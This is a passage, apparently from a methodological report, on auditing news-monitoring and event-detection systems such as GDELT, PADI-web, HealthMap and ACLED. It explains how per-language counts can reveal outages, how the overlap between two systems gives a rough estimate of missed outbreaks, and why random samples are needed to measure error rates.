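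The office could also take extra samples where mistakes are most likely, such as articles that scored just below the filter's threshold or were written in languages that few of the developers read. It would have to calculate a separate bound for each of these, because finding no mistakes in 300 Portuguese articles is not evidence about Thai articles.

### Counting coverage and errors

A sample of discarded articles includes only those the system collected. To find missing sources, an office can count the articles it receives from each country and in each language, then compare the counts with the usual numbers.

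Such counts would reveal a failure that GDELT had in 2025. Klimin (2026) reports in *ReGKG-2025* that GDELT's article-level database has no records from the evening of 14 June to the early hours of 2 July 2025. As a result, the University of Maryland's database of cyber events, which depends on GDELT, identified fewer events for the second half of June. To estimate how many articles were missing, Klimin averaged the counts for the same time on the same weekday in the surrounding weeks. For noon on a Monday, these were 1,291, 1,070 and 1,061, so the expected number was about 1,141, and a count of zero would clearly mean a technical fault rather than a quiet day.

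Separate counts for each language matter because a total can hide a failure. If 2% of a system's articles are in Portuguese and all of them stop arriving, the total falls by only 2%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

Comparing a system with its own past won't reveal a gap that has always been there, though. PADI-web's count of bird-flu events in Canada was always zero, so it could never fall. The office needs an official list or a second system to notice this kind of gap.

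If no official list exists, the overlap between two systems can give a rough estimate of how many events both missed. HealthMap found 33 of the 199 official outbreaks that PADI-web had found, or about 17%. If it also found 17% of all outbreaks, its total of 60 implies that there were

199 × 60 / 33 ≈ 362

outbreaks altogether. The official number was 351, so the estimate is remarkably good. But the same calculation fails for PADI-web and ProMED. The percentages that Arinik and colleagues report imply that about 455 events appeared in both systems, which gives an estimate of about 2,600, only half of the 5,229 in the official database.

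The calculation assumes that one system is no more likely to find an event if the other has found it. But both systems tend to find the events that get the most coverage, so the estimate is usually too low. An office should first remove false events, which push the estimate up, and then treat the result as a rough minimum.

Measuring error rates also requires regular random samples. According to *LEMONADE* (2025), ACLED's quality team checked 1,265 randomly selected events and found 5 with the wrong type and 32 with missing entities, such as a group that took part. Fewer than 1% of the individual labels were wrong. A news-monitoring office could check a random sample of its groups of articles every month and record false merges, false splits and wrong topics separately.

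Small changes from month to month would mean little. If the underlying false-merge rate were 5% and the office checked 200 groups a month, it would find ten false merges on average, but anything from 4 to 16 would be normal. The office should compare several months before and after a change to the software, using the same definition of an event throughout.

The sample must also be random. When Klimin reconstructed part of the missing GDELT data, automatic checks flagged 1,545 records for manual review, and 919 of them were unusable. Reviewing the flagged records was a good way to remove bad ones, but it can't show how many of the 281,001 records that passed the automatic checks were also bad.

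Finally, the office needs to save the text of the articles it samples. In October 2026, Klimin tried to download English articles that GDELT had processed in earlier years, and got usable text from 43% of the links from 2025 and 27% of those from 2020. These figures also exclude duplicates and very short texts, so not all of the losses were dead links. But if an office waited several years to measure its error rate, it could check only articles that were still online, and the small local newspapers that were first to report an outbreak might have disappeared.
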